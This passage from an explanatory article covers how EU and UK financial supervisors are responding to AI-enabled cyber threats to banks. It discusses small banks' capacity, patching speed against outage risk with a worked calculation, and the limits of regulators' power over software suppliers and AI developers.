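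### What the EBA and its sister authorities added

The EBA gave more general advice. In November it called for vigilance, which a supervisor can't easily check in a bank. The three European Supervisory Authorities had also called for vigilance in their September update, according to the EBA's announcement.

The three authorities' work on common expectations will probably matter more. When they endorsed the ESRB's warning in July, they said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what firms should do under existing rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Without common expectations, a bank with subsidiaries in five countries could receive five different sets of instructions.

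A later statement from EU supervisors advised firms on how to prevent, detect and manage AI-related cyber threats. *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*, by the law firm Linklaters, recommended that all financial firms, including those the ECB does not supervise, follow the ECB's instruction to deal with known weaknesses. It also advised them to be ready to explain their preparations to their own regulators.

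### How Britain responded

British authorities issued a warning about two months before the ECB's letter. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the finance ministry told regulated firms that AI models may already exceed skilled practitioners at some cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. They addressed the warning to all the firms they regulate rather than only large banks.

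Britain also had more expertise, because its AI Security Institute had itself tested Claude Mythos Preview. The ECB drew on British work in its own letter. Five of the 13 guides it listed for banks in an annex were British, and only two came from EU bodies.

British law also lets regulators give binding directions to a technology provider that the finance ministry has designated as critical to the financial sector, whereas EU overseers can only make recommendations. The ECB's letter, however, gave each bank a deadline and a team to answer to. A general statement is quicker to issue and reaches more firms, but it is harder to tell afterwards whether a particular firm acted on it.

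### Whether small banks can meet the demands

The ECB's letter doesn't apply to the roughly 1,900 smaller banks in the euro area, which national authorities supervise. Many of them use the same software as the large banks and face the same attackers. If the large banks improve their defences, criminals may well turn to the small ones, as they do in the ESRB's first scenario.

Few small banks could do everything on the ECB's list by themselves. Watching computer systems day and night takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave, and a bank with 80 employees can't spare them. Supervisors have two main answers to this problem.

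Proportionality means asking less of a small, simple firm. DORA already allows for this, and Linklaters gave similar advice. The approach works well for paperwork, since a bank with three important systems needs a much shorter plan than one with 300, but less well for repair times, because an attacker can exploit a flaw as quickly at a small bank as at a large one.

The other option is to share the work, as the ESRB suggested. Germany's more than 300 savings banks already get most of their computing from Finanz Informatik, a company they own. Its specialists can repair a flaw once for all the banks, but a flaw they miss could also affect all of them. Sharing is probably still better for most small banks, provided the shared company receives at least as much scrutiny as a large bank.

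### Whether faster patching causes outages

Supervisors want banks to install software patches faster without interrupting their services. The ESRB acknowledged that these aims can conflict. If too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank may have to either remain exposed or cut testing short. The ESRB cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which by some estimates cost the largest American companies more than $5 billion.

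A hypothetical bank shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose it installs 200 urgent corrections a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage after full testing. The number then triples, and shorter tests raise the chance to 0.3%:

Before: 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 outages a year

After: 600 × 0.003 = 1.8 outages a year

The bank goes from one outage every five years to nearly two a year. It can avoid much of this increase by hurrying only where attackers can reach it most easily. If 60 of the 600 corrections are for internet-facing systems and only those get the shorter test:

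60 × 0.003 + 540 × 0.001 = 0.72 outages a year

This is a good argument for the ECB's order of priorities. A bank can reduce the risk further by installing a patch on a few machines first, or by switching off the vulnerable function until it has tested the patch.

Some extra outages are still likely, and Buch did not say how many the ECB would accept. She asked for procedures that allow fast repairs while keeping systems stable, and told management to review how much risk it will tolerate, including from more frequent patching. This leaves each bank to decide how to balance speed against stability. Managers may reasonably worry that supervisors will blame them for an outage caused by patching quickly, while nobody will notice an intrusion they prevented. Supervisors could help by saying in advance that a short, well-managed outage is better than leaving a dangerous flaw unpatched.

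The same conflict arises during an attack. A system that automatically disconnects anything suspicious gives intruders less time, but it will sometimes cut off a healthy service. When Arkéa disconnected from the interbank payment system, it stopped the thieves but also delayed its customers' transfers.

### Whether supervisors can act on suppliers and AI developers

Buch reminded banks that they remain accountable for outsourced services, and told them to find out whether their suppliers are ready to patch faster. Banks can't patch a supplier's software until the supplier has written the patch. A very large bank may be able to negotiate a deadline with Microsoft, but a small one has to accept the standard contract. Making banks responsible gives them a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but it helps little when every practical alternative is equally slow.

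Financial supervisors have much less power over the other companies and people involved:

| Who has to act | Main EU law | Who enforces it | Strongest tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | DORA | ECB and national supervisors | Binding orders and fines |
| Critical ICT providers | DORA | EBA, EIOPA and ESMA | Recommendations, and fines for refusing to cooperate |
| Software makers | Cyber Resilience Act, fully from December 2027 | National product safety authorities | Fines and removal from the market |
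| Developers of the most capable AI models | AI Act | European Commission | Fines and restrictions on sale |
| Volunteers who maintain open-source software | Largely exempt | Nobody | None |

The Cyber Resilience Act most directly addresses complaints about slow patching, because it will require software makers to fix flaws without delay. Since September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are already using. But the main duties begin 17 months after the ECB's letter, and financial supervisors will not enforce them. Until then, supervisors can press software makers mainly through banks' contracts and DORA oversight. According to Linklaters, the three European authorities have asked technology vendors how they identify and reduce these risks, and will use the answers to decide what to examine next.

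The ESRB saw the AI Act as a possible way to deal with AI developers. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks. The Commission could therefore question a developer about its safeguards, which a bank supervisor cannot do. Such questioning would have little effect on a criminal who has already downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

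The ESRB also wanted the EU to secure timely access to new models for its financial firms and authorities. No financial supervisor can order this, because most of the developers are American and the US government can restrict exports. The ESRB therefore called on governments, AI developers, software makers and banks to act together, and on the EU to build its own capacity and expertise. That is a reasonable aim, but it will take years, and the ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage in the meantime.
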